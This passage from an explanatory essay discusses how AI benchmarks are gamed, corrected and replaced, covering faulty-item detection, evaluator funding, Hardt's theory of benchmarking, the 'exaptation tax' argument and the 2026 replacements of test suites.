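A published audit trail would record how the organiser wrote and checked the items, which faults people later found, how corrections changed the scores, and how many versions of a model a developer tested. It would also give the harness and budget used for each score. Developers could still optimise for the test, but the record would let investors and customers discount the result, so an inflated score would be less likely to bring in money.

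Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes a way to find faulty questions that lets people review a short list instead of the whole test. Sanmi Koyejo, Sang Truong and colleagues looked for questions that an unusually large number of models failed. A language model then examined these questions and explained what might be wrong with them. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws, though that figure does not measure how many faulty questions the method missed. In one case, a grading program had rejected "5 dollars" because the answer key had "$5".

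Correcting a benchmark can greatly change how models rank. In one comparison, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from last to second place after the researchers revised the benchmark. But Koyejo described the reaction from benchmark makers as "mixed", because many want reliable tests but don't want to commit to maintaining them. Researchers usually get much more credit for publishing a benchmark than for correcting it years later.

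An organiser that publishes every faulty item, with its correction, also gives developers more material to train on. It could publish the details only after it retires the item, but users would then have to wait for the evidence that a score was wrong.

Clinical trials and civil aviation combine independent review or audits with compulsory reporting. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* uses both as models for AI evaluation, but notes that AI changes faster than aircraft designs do and that people disagree more about what to measure in AI.

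### Independent money for evaluators

An evaluator such as Arena, which sells services to the developers it ranks, has reasons to keep them happy. A government or foundation could pay instead, as DARPA once paid for tests of speech recognition. This would remove one motive for generous rules on private testing and early access, but developers would still gain as much from a high score.

Dave and colleagues ran a small simulation in which the evaluator charges developers for extra attempts and gives paying customers early information about new benchmarks. In two runs with language models, the gap between scores and satisfaction widened by 0.011 and 0.008. One would expect the gap to widen when developers can buy more attempts and publish the best result. But two runs are very few, and the researchers had removed the usual delay in reporting scores to make the effect as strong as possible.

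Their results on competition were mixed. Market concentration rose slightly in the rule-based runs and fell slightly in the two runs with language models, but neither change was clearly distinguishable from chance.

The case for independent funding therefore depends more on experience in other industries, such as credit rating, where issuers paid the agencies that rated them before the 2008 financial crisis. Even with independent funding, evaluators would need access to unreleased models, which developers can refuse. A government that funds evaluations may also want favourable results if it funds AI companies too.

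### Problems nobody has solved

A benchmark made of unsolved problems can't have leaked answers. Epoch AI now runs one called FrontierMath: Open Problems, and its researcher Greg Burnham discusses what makes a benchmark informative in *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026). Models can succeed on unsolved problems, as the invariant subspace problem showed.

Such a test gives good evidence of ability but measures its growth poorly. If a model solves 2 of 20 problems, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 1% to 32%. Each problem can also be used only once, since the published solution can enter the next model's training data. Two systems that solve different problems are hard to compare. Outside mathematics and programming, checking a solution may take months of laboratory work.

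### Hardt's case for a science of benchmarks

Moritz Hardt, the computer scientist who helped invent the Ladder, thinks better theory can repair benchmarking. His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (listed under 2025 by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems), begins with the standard complaints about narrow goals and gaming. Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (October 2026), summarises his view that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

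Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". In an earlier essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he says that statisticians recommended locking test data away, whereas machine-learning researchers put theirs online and competed on it for years. This should have failed under the usual theory, but the field made enormous progress. He wants to know why, so that researchers can keep what worked.

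His main answer is that benchmarks are good at ranking models and bad at giving absolute scores. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data, making it as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the important model designs of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

The Ladder may partly explain this success. If developers use a test only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best, and ignore small changes, they are following the Ladder's rules without knowing it.

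Hardt argues that language models have undermined this stability. Evaluators don't know what the models have seen in training, so he favours equal preparation. Modern leaderboards also combine many tasks, and the order of two models in the combined ranking can depend on which other models are included, even weak ones. Suppose model A beats model B on three tests and B beats A on two. A leads with an average place of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Now add a weak model C that comes last on the first three tests but second on the other two, between B and A. A's average worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

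AI judges are a further problem because they favour their own answers. Researchers can correct for this bias by having people grade some of the answers. But once the new models are as good as the judge, even the best correction reduces the random error by at most about 29%, as much as doubling the number of human grades would.

These precise results support Hardt's claim that benchmarking can be studied scientifically. But rankings alone cannot show whether capability rises as fast as scores.

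### What benchmarks may shut out

Freiesleben and Zezulka call the expectation that a new method must beat the best existing score the "iron rule" of machine learning, a phrase they take from Hardt's book. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this rule eliminates ideas whose value nobody can measure yet, an objection that would hold even if every score were accurate.

They compare research to evolution, in which a feature that evolved for one purpose can later serve another. Some jaw bones of mammals' ancestors became part of the ear. Similarly, graphics chips designed for computer games later made deep learning practical. This change of use, called exaptation, can happen only if the original survives long enough. Benchmarks impose what they call an "exaptation tax", because researchers struggle to fund or publish work that doesn't raise a score.

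Their best example is neural networks, which lost ground in the late 1990s to support vector machines, a method that did better on the tests of the time. A few researchers kept working on neural networks anyway. With more data and faster chips, these networks later became the basis of nearly all modern AI.

The same history can also support the case for benchmarks. In 2012, results on the ImageNet benchmark convinced the field that the neglected method was better. A shared test lets outsiders prove the majority wrong, provided they can afford to compete. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks have been extraordinarily effective at this, but say that benchmarks drew on ideas others had already developed.

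They also concede that nobody can observe the discoveries that benchmarks prevented, so the size of the loss is unknown. They reply that conservationists protect species without knowing which will prove useful. That is a reason to keep some variety in research, but it doesn't show how much variety is worth funding.

The argument is more persuasive for AI safety than for capabilities such as recognising a bird in a photograph, because people disagree about what it means for a system to be safe or aligned with human values. A benchmark that becomes popular early could lead researchers to settle on the wrong definition. Lotfi and colleagues propose that conferences accept the best papers under several criteria, that funders support work over longer periods, and that reviewers choose partly at random among papers of similar quality.

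They do not want to abolish benchmarks. The two camps also overlap, since Koyejo, who works on finding faulty test questions, is one of the position paper's twelve authors.

### Does a new benchmark end the loop?

Evaluators spent much of 2026 replacing or repairing their tests. In October, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. It also reported that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, which made Humanity's Last Exam. With that many questions, the score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the test can distinguish models that differ by several points. But later models can improve on that score by at most 32 points.

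Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that it is much clearer how developers can raise scores than how evaluators can create meaningful tests at the frontier. Raising a score is expensive, but developers can see whether they are succeeding, while evaluators may not learn for months that a new test measures the wrong thing.

A combined index reduces how much a developer gains by preparing for one test. If ten benchmarks count equally, a 10-point gain on one raises the index by only 1 point. But developers still know exactly which ten tests to prepare for, and if the list changes, new index scores can't be compared with old ones until the evaluator retests earlier models.

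The record of programming benchmarks suggests that replacing a benchmark moves the loop of scores, investment and optimisation to a new target. SWE-Bench Pro replaced SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI stopped recommending it within five months. Lotfi and colleagues see replacement as the usual response to saturation, with researchers changing the test without questioning the system that made it so important.

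Replacing a benchmark with a harder one can even keep the loop between scores, investment and optimisation going when saturation would have stopped it, because developers again have room to improve and a new score to publish.

That can still be progress if the new test is better. Developers might move money from memorising old Django fixes to more varied programming, and more of each score gain would then reflect capability. For a short time after introducing a test, evaluators can also run it on models whose developers did not know about it. A refined version of an existing test offers less of this advantage, since developers have had plenty of time to prepare for the original.
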